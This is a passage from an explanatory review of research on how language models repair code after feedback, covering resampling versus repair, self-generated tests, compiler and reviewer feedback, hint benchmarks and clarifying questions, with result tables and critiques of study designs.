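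Repair beat fresh sampling by at most 8% in relative terms for GPT-4 on APPS, 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, and 3% for GPT-3.5 on HumanEval. With small sample budgets, it often gained nothing. Repair worked best when the model used its budget on varied first programs. With ten initial programs and one repair each, GPT-4 solved 1.05 times as many APPS tasks as with 20 fresh samples. With two initial programs and ten repairs each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh samples. A larger set of first programs is more likely to contain one that is nearly right.

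Counting only the number of programs favours repair because it leaves out the tokens used for explanations. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis with a token budget and found the same overall trends.

They suspected the models were bad at working out what was wrong, and tested this in two ways. First, they had a stronger model write the explanations for a weaker one, which beat both the weaker model's own repairs and fresh samples at every budget. Second, they recruited 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 33.3% of the time when based on its own explanations and 52.6% when based on the human ones. On contest problems the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. The researchers judged 32 of 80 GPT-4 explanations obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 human ones. Only the human explanations ever expressed uncertainty.

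Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, used a measure called pass n@k. The model writes k programs, n of them are submitted, and the score is the chance that at least one submission passes the hidden tests. The researchers chose the submissions by their results on a few public tests, which also supplied the error messages between turns. They used the hidden tests only for final grading, so the model could not fit its repairs to them.

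Whether more turns helped depended on the measure. With Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems, pass@10 kept rising as the number of turns increased. But under a fixed budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, conversations of at most three turns worked best. The table shows the percentage for pass 1@3, which allows three programs and one submission, on the same benchmark.

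| Model | Three fresh samples | Fresh samples with a reasoning prompt | Three turns with test errors | Three turns with test errors and a reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.3 | 28.9 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 32.9 | 31.8 | 35.4 | 40.1 |

Multiple turns alone helped the two Llama models slightly and hurt GPT-4o. They helped all three when a prompt also made the model reason, for example about the problem or its failed attempt. The comparison isn't quite even because pass n@k counts programs but not the tokens spent on reasoning.

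More detailed error messages didn't reliably help. When Zheng and colleagues gave the models debugger output, their successive programs became more similar, which suggests that the models were patching their first idea. Patching can fix a small bug, but contest problems often need a different algorithm.

### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, a version of MBPP with extra tests. After a failed first attempt, each model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions. In the first, it got the original prompt again. In the second, it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. The third added the test output, and the fourth also asked for a written diagnosis before the new code. The second condition serves as a placebo, because its repair prompt gives the model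 no useful information about the fault.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by the end.

| Model | First attempt | Original prompt again | Failed program and notice | With test output | With test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, fresh samples gained 18.3 points over the first attempt, while repair with test output gained 12.2 points and used twice as many output tokens. For the 7B model, the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant, although the written diagnosis used 2.5 times as many tokens as fresh samples.

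When the models saw their failed code, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh samples. Verma calls this anchoring. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, he added two solved tasks to the prompt, and scores did not change significantly. He also repeated the main experiment with a different model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where showing a failed program lowered scores by 13.8 points for the 1.3B model and 4.5 points for the 6.7B model. Across both families, the drop was smaller for models with better first attempts. This is likely because a better model's failed program is closer to a correct one, so staying near it does less harm.

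This trend suggests that repair might beat resampling in stronger models, and some evidence supports this. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 tasks, with error messages from the scoring tests as feedback. For four models, it compared the results with pass@5 from fresh samples. Repair did worse than resampling for Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%), equally well for Qwen3 32B (92.7%), and better for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%).

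These leads amount to four tasks for the 70B model and about six for Scout. Besides the feedback, the two methods differed in their sampling settings, with repair using the most predictable setting and the fresh samples a more random one. Arimbur also reports that repair used about half as many tokens for the 70B model, 112,000 against 231,000. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, which took 236 attempts, while resampling always drew five samples per task, or 820. Each repair attempt therefore used more tokens on average than a fresh sample, and resampling that stopped at the first success would probably have used fewer tokens than repair.

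Arimbur also tested reasoning models, but left the Gemini models out of the resampling comparison and ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. Over four repair rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 73.2% to 90.2% on HumanEval. Its first score was low partly because reasoning text in its answers sometimes confused the program that extracted the code, so some repairs probably fixed an answer's format rather than a coding mistake. The older finding that repair gains little with equal compute still holds for small models and looks weaker for mid-sized ones. These experiments don't test it for current reasoning models, which already revise drafts in their hidden reasoning before they answer.

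### Asking for a better version

Users often ask a model to improve its code without naming a fault. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) studied the effect of doing this for 12 turns. They gave 50 tasks from DS-1000, a benchmark of data science problems, to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and a short instruction. Three instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"), and two asked for faster or more readable code.

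The researchers ran the program from every turn on the benchmark's tests, and each turn's pass rate is the share of tasks whose program passed at that turn. This rate can fall, but Verma's and Arimbur's cumulative scores cannot, because they count a task as solved from its first success onwards. Suppose a model solves 45 of 50 tasks at first, never solves the other five, and has broken all 45 working programs by turn 4. Its turn-by-turn rate drops from 90% to 0%, while its cumulative rate stays at 90%.

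Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B had their highest pass rates at turn 1, with Claude at 90% in one condition. These rates often fell to nearly 0% by turn 4. The two weaker models also declined early and did not recover. Further vague requests rarely fixed code that was still incorrect after three or four turns.

The design makes this decline steeper than it would be in an ordinary chat. After turn 1, the model no longer had the task description, so it could not check its changes against the requirement and might rename a variable or change an output that the tests relied on. But not every task went this way. In one case that Javaji and colleagues detail, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a plotting program 11 times when told to make it better, and it passed at 10 of the 12 turns. It failed once because of an undefined name and once because of an unclosed string, then recovered. Meanwhile, another model's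 rating of how well the code suited such a simple problem fell from 7 out of 10 to 1.

Claude's programs also got longer, with on average about 44 times as many lines at turn 12 as at turn 1 when the instruction was "make it better" or "refine it", and 24 times as many with "improve it". Requests for speed or readability led to much less growth. Code also grew in some of Bohr's sessions after he asked for improvements. A vague request gives no stopping point, so the model may keep adding to programs that already work.

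### Tests the model writes for itself

Tests that a model writes for itself give it something specific to check, but they may be wrong. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models write ten tests per task, run their programs on them and revise any program that failed. On HumanEval, 85% to 90% of the expected outputs were correct, but only 44% to 59% of the test sets had no errors, and a single wrong output can mislead the model.

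Such tests help more when the model's first programs are often wrong. Suppose a model writes correct programs for 90 of 100 tasks, and 40% of its test sets contain a mistake. If mistakes in the tests are unrelated to whether the program is correct, the faulty sets reject 36 correct programs, while there are only 10 wrong programs to catch, so most test failures are false alarms. If the model writes only 46 correct programs, the faulty sets reject about 18 of them, and up to 54 failures point to real bugs.

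The results fit this reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds of correction in which it saw details of the failed tests it had written itself. The score fell to 86.6% when the model learned only that its program had failed, and rose to 94.5% when it saw full details from the benchmark's correct tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, GPT-4o gained about 3 points from its own tests when it saw only the verdict, while Claude lost 6.5 points when it saw the details.

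The researchers also tried hiding the verdict and the expected outputs. The model saw only the test inputs and the values of the program's variables during execution, and had to judge whether the code was right. This removed most of the harm, but the gains were small. On LiveCodeBench, all four models improved by 0.5 to 1.6 points after two rounds.

Newer systems let the model correct its tests as well as its code. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B write tests before the code, run both, and revise either one for up to ten rounds, without access to the real tests. On 455 functions from real Python projects, GPT-5 mini solved 78.2% with TDD-Agent and 61.3% with mini-SWE-agent, a simple general-purpose agent. DeepSeek rose from 84.2% to 90.8% and Qwen from 53.0% to 59.3%. Most of the improvement from repeated rounds came before round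 6 or 7.

The tests improved too. When Yu and colleagues ran them on the correct implementations, more passed in later rounds, so the models were removing some of their own mistakes. The gains also depended on how long a model kept working. DeepSeek often continued after its code had passed its tests, and it gained most from the extra rounds. Qwen sometimes stopped while its tests were still failing.

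These gains combine the effects of the tests and a different set of tools. A simpler experiment by the same team isolates the effect of writing tests first. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 mini solved 53.1% of problems with a bare prompt, 67.4% when told to reason before coding, and 70.0% when told to write tests before coding. Writing tests beat ordinary reasoning by 2.6 points for this model, 1.9 for Qwen and 0.4 for DeepSeek. Much of the benefit of writing tests may therefore come from thinking about the requirement in advance.

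The evidence that writing extra test files helps strong agents is weak. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% (359 tasks), while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to write test files, it did so on nearly every task and still solved 359, gaining 27 tasks it had failed before and losing 27 it had solved. When they told Kimi not to write them, it solved 13 fewer tasks and used 49% fewer input tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9 fewer with the same instruction.

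None of these differences was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a real loss of several points for Kimi. The agents could run the project's existing tests and quick checks in every condition, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

The benchmark *VIBEPASS* (2026) examines an earlier step, finding the fault. It gave 12 frontier models 173 programs with hidden bugs and asked them to write a test that exposes the bug and then repair the code. The models' own tests worked as well as external ones or better, which is more encouraging than the 2025 results on fixed test sets. Their main difficulty was diagnosing the fault, which Olausson and colleagues had identified in 2023 as the bottleneck for GPT-4, a much weaker model.

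## Feedback from compilers, tests and reviewers

Compilers, tests and reviewers can supply some of the diagnosis that models struggle to make themselves. Their feedback can contain up to three pieces of information: that the program failed, where it failed, and how to fix it.

In one sample exchange that Han and colleagues wrote for ConvCodeWorld, the program should sort a list in ascending order but sorts it in descending order. The compiler finds no errors because the program is valid Python. A test shows that the output for a particular list differs from the expected one. A novice pastes in the test result and adds that the order looks reversed. An expert could say to flip the comparison inside the loop. The table follows Han and colleagues' classification of these messages.

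| Feedback | Where is the fault? | How should the model fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler message | Only for invalid code | No information |
| Results of some tests | Only for the cases those tests cover | No information |
| Results of all tests | For every failing case | No information |
| Novice's comment | Mostly repeats the messages above | Sometimes, and possibly wrong |
| Expert's comment | Yes | Yes |

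A bare "the code is wrong" ranks below all of these because it indicates only that the program failed. The order is approximate, since for a missing bracket a compiler message is more precise than any test.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) was an early study of such feedback. It used pretrained models without further training. If the task description includes unit tests (small tests of a single function), the harness runs them and returns the errors and results to the model. The model can also explain its own code in words, as programmers sometimes do to a rubber duck. In the study, these explanations also helped, especially when there were no tests.

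### Nine combinations in ConvCodeWorld

Han and colleagues compared nine combinations of feedback using the plain-language version of BigCodeBench. The model always got compiler messages, because they take almost no resources to produce. The researchers combined these with no tests, three tests or all of a task's tests, and with no comment, a novice's comment or an expert's comment. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of comment. As the novice, it mostly put the compiler and test output into words, and as the expert, it compared the model's program with the reference solution and described what needed to change.

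After its first attempt, each model has up to ten turns to correct its program. The researchers report recall, the share of tasks solved by the end, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives more credit for solving a task in fewer turns. A task scores 1 if the first program is correct, 1/2 if the second is, 1/3 if the third is, and so on, or 0 if none is. MRR is the average of these scores over all tasks.

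With compiler messages and expert comments, GPT-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, solved 89.7% of tasks (recall) and had an MRR of 63.1. The 46.0% of tasks that it solved with its first program contribute 46.0 points to the MRR. The other 43.7% contribute 17.1 points, an average reciprocal rank of about 0.39, so most of these solutions must have come on the second or third program. GPT-4o solved more tasks with its first program and had a slightly higher MRR (63.3), but its recall was only 82.3%.

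The table gives recall for five of the 21 models. Every column after "No feedback" includes compiler messages.

| Model | No feedback | Compiler only | Three tests | All tests | All tests, novice | Expert | All tests, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 | 72.5 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.4 | 45.4 | 56.2 | 64.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
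| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35.2 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 37.5 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 83.1 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.8 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 23.0 | 30.5 | 61.7 | 55.2 |

These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are long out of date. The pattern is more useful than the scores.

Compiler messages added nothing because the models' Python almost always compiled, as did all of CodeLlama 7B's first programs. The result does not carry over to languages with stricter compilers. *PROBE* (2026) tested compiler feedback in several languages, including Rust, whose compiler explains errors in detail. Pass@1 rose by about 5 points on average, and by 7 points for Qwen2.5 14B. Compiler feedback helped more than putting an example in the prompt.

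Test results helped stronger models much more than weaker ones. GPT-4-0613 gained 24.5 points from seeing all the tests, while CodeLlama 7B gained 1.2. A failed test gives an input and a wrong output, and the model has to work out the cause. CodeLlama 7B mostly couldn't do this, but it gained another 7.5 points when a novice's comment put the same test results into words. GPT-4-0613 gained only 2 more points from the novice's comment, presumably because it could already interpret the raw results.

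Expert comments helped every model and nearly removed the differences between some of them. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 82.8% of the tasks with expert comments, about the same as GPT-4o with the same help and far more than GPT-4o without it.

More feedback sometimes lowered scores. CodeLlama 7B did worse when it received all the tests as well as the expert's comments, and Qwen1.5-32B fell from 75.9% to 57.1%. Han and colleagues suspect that several messages at once distract weaker models.

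### How much of the gain belongs to the helper?

The simulated expert has access to the correct answer, so the 89.7% score measures GPT-4-0613 together with that help. It is well above the roughly 60% that leading models now score on BigCodeBench without help. Some of the 43.7-point gain may come from feedback that revealed parts of the solution.

In the all-tests condition, the model sees results from the same tests that decide its score, so it can fit its program to them. The three-test condition is a better measure because the program must also pass tests the model hasn't seen. But BigCodeBench averages only 5.6 tests per task, so three tests usually reveal more than half of them. For GPT-4-0613, the first three tests account for 14.3 points of the gain and the remaining tests for 10.2.

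Han and colleagues checked whether the expert leaks the solution by searching its comments for "ground truth code", the label its prompt gives to the reference solution. The phrase appeared in 2.5% of GPT-4o's comments, compared with 51.1% for GPT-4-0613 and 31.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, which is one reason they chose GPT-4o as the expert. They also checked for corrected code, which appeared in 0.1% of GPT-4o's comments.

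Second, they compared one turn of expert comments with one turn in which the model saw the reference solution. GPT-4-0613 scored 46.0% without feedback, 70.0% with a comment and 97.9% with the solution. GPT-4o scored 50.8%, 68.5% and 79.7%. Since the comments helped much less than the solution, the researchers conclude that exposure to the correct code doesn't explain the improvement from comments.

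The checks show that the helper rarely copies out the answer, but they don't measure how much of the answer it conveys in words. "Remove duplicates before sorting" contains neither code nor the suspicious phrase, yet it may be all that the model was missing. In the paper's comparison, a single comment gave GPT-4-0613 about 46% of the gain it got from the full solution, and GPT-4o about 61%. Over ten turns of compiler messages and comments, GPT-4o reached 82.3%, more than it scored after seeing the solution once.

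The simulated comments may also be more useful than those of real users. Two people rated samples of GPT-4o's expert comments and of real feedback from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations. They judged 55% of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35% of the real ones. They found 25% of the simulated comments and 30% of the real ones typical of a human expert. Simulating the comments cost at most $215 per model, and the researchers estimate that paying people to write them would have cost about $14,800.

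### The same reviewer with and without the solution

In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) more directly measured the value of knowing the solution. They collected 572 Python tasks from HumanEval, CoderEval and SWE-bench Verified, each with a faulty program. For the first two benchmarks, the faulty programs were either altered versions of correct code or models' failed answers. The SWE-bench tasks already had real bugs, and the researchers kept only those that a change to one function could fix.

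Five models then had one chance to repair each program with each of six kinds of feedback. A language model, such as GPT-4o mini, wrote the comments for both the "expert" and "skilled" reviewers. The "expert" reviewer differed from the "skilled" one in having seen the reference solution. The compiler feedback came from pylint, a program that checks Python code without running it. The mixed condition combined test results, pylint's output, the bare message and the expert's comment. The table gives the percentage of programs repaired, averaged over the five models.

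| Feedback | Repaired | Difference from the bare message |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 63.6 | +10.5 |
| Expert reviewer | 62.9 | +9.8 |
| Test results | 57.9 | +4.8 |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1 | – |
| Compiler (pylint) | 49.2 | −3.9 |
| Skilled reviewer | 48.8 | −4.3 |

The bare message is a useful baseline because, like the placebo in Verma's experiment, it contains no information about the fault. The differences in the last column therefore come from the content of the feedback. ConvCodeWorld has no such baseline, so some of its gains may come from having more attempts.

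Giving the reviewer access to the solution raised scores by about 14 points. Without it, scores were lower than with no reviewer. One reason could be that the reviewer, GPT-4o mini, is weaker than most of the models it advised, and a wrong comment can mislead a good model. A stronger reviewer might do better without the solution. In Olausson and colleagues' experiment, explanations from a stronger model helped a weaker one.

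In one task, the program passed too many arguments to a function that checks digital signatures, and the model's repair depended on the feedback it received. Given a test report with the exact error, the model removed the extra argument. Given Pylint's warnings about unused arguments, it made a partial fix that kept the original error. The reviewer without the solution suggested several changes, including some to how the program handled encryption keys, and the model wrote a more complicated program that still failed. The reviewer with the solution pointed out the mismatch, and the model fixed it.

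Each further round of feedback helped less. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-4o repaired 45.6% of programs after one round of test results, 51.5% after two and 53.2% after three. With only the bare message, its repair rate rose from 41.0% to 48.0% over the same three rounds, a gain of 7.0 points compared with 7.6 with test results. Most of GPT-4o's improvement from extra rounds on these tasks could therefore have come from retrying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet benefited more from the test results, gaining 9.2 points over three rounds with them and 5.1 with the bare message.

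*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study's first version with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new averages were within a point of the originals, and test results were again the best feedback overall. The repeat reused the original faulty programs and messages, so it confirms that the measurements are repeatable, but not that the pattern holds for other tasks.

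Lalonde and colleagues then tested Java programs, 50 with logical errors and 50 that didn't compile. GPT-4o mini repaired logical errors about as well after "The code is wrong. Please fix it." as after test results, and the difference between compiler messages and the bare message wasn't significant either. With 50 programs in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The Java test results may also have been less informative, because they had converted the tests into checks that a condition is true, which normally report that the condition was false without giving the expected and actual values. They suggest that differences in how informative the messages were may partly explain the result.

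### Hints in six steps

If the result depends on how much the helper reveals, an evaluator can try to control that amount. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally et al., 2026) does so with PAIR-Bench, which contains 440 incorrect Python programs that people submitted to the contest site Codeforces. Each program initially passes between 10% and 55% of its tests.

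The model first tries to repair the program without help. If any hidden test still fails, the harness groups the failing tests into scenarios, such as tests that follow the same path through the correct program and produce the same type of error. It picks the scenario with the most failing tests and prompts a helper model, GPT-OSS 120B, for a hint about that scenario at a set level of detail. The examples below are for a program that mishandles repeated values.

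| Level | What the hint reveals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptom | The output is too large |
| 2 | The type of input | It fails when values repeat |
| 3 | What the program doesn't track | It keeps too little information about repeats |
| 4 | The likely location | The loop that updates the count |
| 5 | The missing idea | One occurrence and several must count differently |
| 6 | The direction of the repair | Add up repeats instead of overwriting them |

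Hints start at level 1. When the model fixes a scenario, the next scenario starts one level lower, if possible, and when it fails, the next hint is one level higher. The harness rejects any hint that reveals information reserved for a higher level, and the helper writes another. The helper has access to the hidden tests and the reference solution, but the model never does. Each model gets up to ten turns in total and up to three per scenario.

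DeepSeek V3.2 repaired 65.7% of the programs without help and 99.3% by the end. Gemma 3 27B, the weakest of the eight models, rose from 10.2% to 72.0%. DeepSeek also needed the least help, resolving more scenarios with level 1 and 2 hints than any other model did.

In a control experiment, two models could revise their code for the same number of turns without hints. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rose from 53.2% to 78.6% without hints and to 95.5% with them. Qwen3 Coder 30B rose from 35.9% to 57.7% without hints and to 90.9% with them. Retrying therefore accounts for about 60% of Gemini's total gain and about 40% of Qwen's, and the hints account for the rest.

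Le and colleagues also let the same helper write hints without assigning it a scenario or a level. The models did better with these uncontrolled hints, but their results varied more across three runs. Llama 3.3 70B repaired 90.8% of the programs on average, compared with 85.6% with controlled hints, but the standard deviation was 4.3 points instead of 0.3. An unrestricted helper sometimes reveals the decisive fact immediately and sometimes describes a minor symptom, so the score partly depends on which hints the model happens to get.

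The choice of helper still affects scores even when the hints are controlled. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the helper instead of GPT-OSS 120B, Llama's final score fell from 85.9% to 75.0% and Mistral Small's from 79.8% to 67.5%. The ranking of the three models tested stayed the same, so comparisons between models under one helper are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

Models also mostly fixed only the problems that hints described. DeepSeek repaired 72% of the tests in the scenario that a hint targeted, but the other failing tests it repaired amounted to only 10% of all tests. The gap is smaller than it looks because the two percentages have different denominators, but it was similar for all eight models.

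### When feedback changes the ranking

People often use single-pass scores to choose between models, which only works if the best model on the first attempt is also the best after feedback. *When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ten models on 400 tasks from APPS, 75 from ClassEval and 70 from LiveCodeBench.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet first made each task underspecified by shortening its description to one sentence. For example, one APPS problem is to calculate how long a passenger must wait for lunch on a plane. The short version mentions two flight attendants moving from front to back but omits the order in which they serve the seats. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then played the user, with access to the full question and a correct solution, and instructions not to reveal the solution. The model being tested received up to five rounds of feedback. In this design only the user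 offers information, whereas in other experiments the model can ask for it.

The researchers compared four styles of feedback: one sentence, a paragraph, suggested changes to specific lines of code, and a rewritten question of similar length. In two other conditions without a user, the model got either the full question and a single attempt, or the short question and five rounds of its own criticism. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over the ten models. This gives partial credit to programs that pass only some of a task's tests, so it isn't comparable to the share of tasks solved.

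| Dataset | Full question, one attempt | Short question, self-criticism | Sentence | Paragraph | Code changes | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 33.5 | 3.4 | 27.1 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 28.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.9 | 27.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 18.3 |
| ClassEval | 71.4 | 48.3 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 69.3 |

The models could not recover the missing requirements through self-criticism. When the user gave them paragraphs or code changes, they scored close to what they had scored with the full question, and sometimes higher. Because the user could see the solution, it may have supplied advice on solving the problem as well as the missing facts.

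The ranking of the ten models changed in every dataset. The researchers measured the change by adding up how many places each model moved and dividing by the largest possible total, so 0 means the same order and 1 means a reversed one. For code changes, the value was between 0.22 and 0.35, compared with their figure of 0.73 for unrelated rankings, so the order shifted noticeably but was far from random. The best models tended to stay near the top, and the weaker ones moved more. LiveCodeBench had the largest shifts, with some models moving four places, but it was also the smallest sample, and models with similar scores could have swapped places by chance.

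Newer evidence suggests that the differences can be much larger. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares results from the same number of attempts with and without feedback. Its score, seq@5, works like pass@5, except that after each failure the model sees its earlier programs and the feedback on them. The full study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test coding, and four models were tested on each. These are MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro, harder versions of MBPP and HumanEval.

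Feedback can widen or narrow the measured gap between models, depending on the task. On 40 HumanEval Pro tasks, the best and worst models were 10.8 points apart under pass@5 and 51.7 points apart when they saw details of the failed tests. On 45 MBPP Pro tasks, the gap grew from 18.5 to 31.1 points. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark for following complex instructions, feedback narrowed the gap from 33.3 to 6.7 points.

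The researchers also simulated a developer who tries the models on ten HumanEval Pro tasks, picks the best one and then uses it with feedback on new tasks. When the developer compared the models by pass@5, the selected model solved 70.8% of the new tasks on average. When the developer compared them by their results over three attempts with feedback, the selected model solved 96.8%, and the trial was about 20% cheaper because sequential attempts often succeeded early.

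The coding results have two limits. The test details could include expected outputs from the tests that decide the score, so some models may have been better at fitting their code to those cases. The sample is also small, with four models and about 40 tasks, although a gap of 51.7 points is far too large to be due to chance. The three-round trial resembles the final test more closely than pass@5 does, so it should predict that test better, but the size of the difference is surprising.

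### Problems that models have already failed

Some experiments test feedback on problems that the models have already got wrong. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (Zhang and Kothari, 2026) first tested DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 450 problems from the practice site LeetCode, in Python and Java. It then allowed up to ten attempts on each of the 32 problems that the models failed most often. After a wrong answer, the feedback contained the failing test and its expected output. If a program was too slow, the feedback was only an instruction to make the algorithm faster.

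All four models solved many more of these problems with feedback than on the first try. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of the 32 in either language, but it reached 68.8% in the runs the researchers used to choose its settings. The researchers conclude that models have ability that shows up with feedback but not in a single attempt.

This conclusion is too strong, because choosing problems that the models had already failed guarantees some improvement. Suppose a model solves a certain problem 30% of the time, but fails it in the first experiment, so the researchers add it to the set of hard problems. Without any feedback, the model still has a 30% chance of solving it on the next attempt, and a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The experiment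 had no control in which the models retried the same problems without feedback. The researchers also raised the temperature, which controls randomness in sampling, from 0.1 to 0.9 for three of the models between the two experiments.

Their breakdown by type of error is more informative, since it compares failures within the same experiment. They count an error as fixed if the next program passes more tests, even if it still fails some. In Python, the models fixed 83% of runtime errors (crashes while the program runs), 34% of wrong answers and 19% of programs that exceeded the time limit. A crash usually comes with a message that identifies the problem. The time-limit message doesn't include an input or a location, and the fix is often a different algorithm.

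Their case studies include both extremes. On a problem about making all the numbers in a list equal at minimum cost, o4-mini's first program passed 98.3% of the tests. The model used two failing cases to widen the set of target values it considered, and its third program passed every test. On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs in a row that were too slow, and the share of tests passed barely moved from 99.56%.

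### Learning to use feedback

The two reasoning models in Zhang and Kothari's study fixed wrong answers about twice as often as their non-reasoning counterparts. In Python, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 60% of its wrong answers and DeepSeek-V3 fixed 29%, while o4-mini fixed 52% and GPT-4.1 mini fixed 24%. All four got the same kind of message, so the difference comes from how well they used it, although each model had a different set of mistakes to repair.

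Pan and colleagues found that after feedback, weaker models such as Gemma 7B often changed many characters without changing which tests passed, while stronger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could make small edits with large effects. In 2026, Yen and colleagues found that some models resubmitted the same answer, and some fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke requirements they had met before.

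Training can improve a model's use of feedback. *RLEF* (2024) used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on CodeContests problems. The model writes a program, sees error messages and test results, and tries again. It earns a reward only if its final program passes a separate set of tests that it hasn't seen, so training can reinforce whatever it does with the feedback along the way. The paper reports that models became effective over several attempts after training, having previously made poor use of execution results. They received the same kind of feedback before and after, so the improvement had to come from the models.

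Skill at using feedback may be specific to the kind of feedback used in training. Han and colleagues tested ReflectionCoder, a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained with compiler messages, full test results and novice-style comments. With that combination, the 33B version solved 57.2% of the tasks, just above the original model's 56.6%. With expert comments instead of tests and novice comments, it solved 81.4%, below the original's 85.4%. Training on reasoning also had mixed effects. A Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved 72.7% with full test results, compared with 67.7% for its base model, but 82.0% with expert comments, compared with 84.6%.

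More recent work combines this kind of reinforcement learning with direct practice in repairing code. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, trained GLM-4.7-Flash on C++ programs with compiler errors and failing tests, and used the results of running its code as rewards. On 26 C++ tasks, their best version solved 45.2% in the first round of testing and 61.5% within two rounds. These results are weak evidence of a general skill because the model had trained on six of the 26 tasks, the researchers changed the prompts during development, and the figures come from four selected trials. Some of the 16-point gain would also have come from a second attempt alone.

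## Clarifying questions

Compilers, tests and reviewers respond to code after a model has written it, but a model can also ask the user about the request before answering. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides this skill into three separately measurable parts: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that gets it from the user, and using the answer in the code.

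In the second-largest task, a model might miss the ambiguity about duplicates and simply return the second entry of the sorted list. It might ask the wrong question, such as whether the code has to be fast. Or it might be told that duplicates count once and still return the sorting version. All of these programs fail the same hidden test, so the final score doesn't show which mistake the model made.

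### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system that detects gaps by comparing several programs for the same request. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes some test inputs, and an ordinary program makes many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model writes several programs for the request, and the harness runs them all on these inputs. If their outputs always match, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
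3. If the outputs differ, the harness groups the programs by behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.
4. The harness adds the questions and answers to the task description, and the model writes a new program.

For the second-largest task, the input [5, 5, 3] would separate the programs that return 5 from those that return 3. The harness doesn't need the correct output, because it only checks whether the programs' outputs differ.

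Disagreement between programs is an imperfect signal that a request is unclear. Programs can differ because some contain bugs, and then the user gets a question about a clear request. They can also agree because the model made the same wrong guess every time, and then the user gets no question.

Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). On a cleaned set of 427 MBPP tasks, it flagged 140 as ambiguous and generated an average of 2.85 questions about each. GPT-4's pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8% when ten programmers answered the questions, and to 78.7% when a language model did. With the language model's answers, GPT-4's average over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8% and ChatGPT's from 58.6% to 67.2%.

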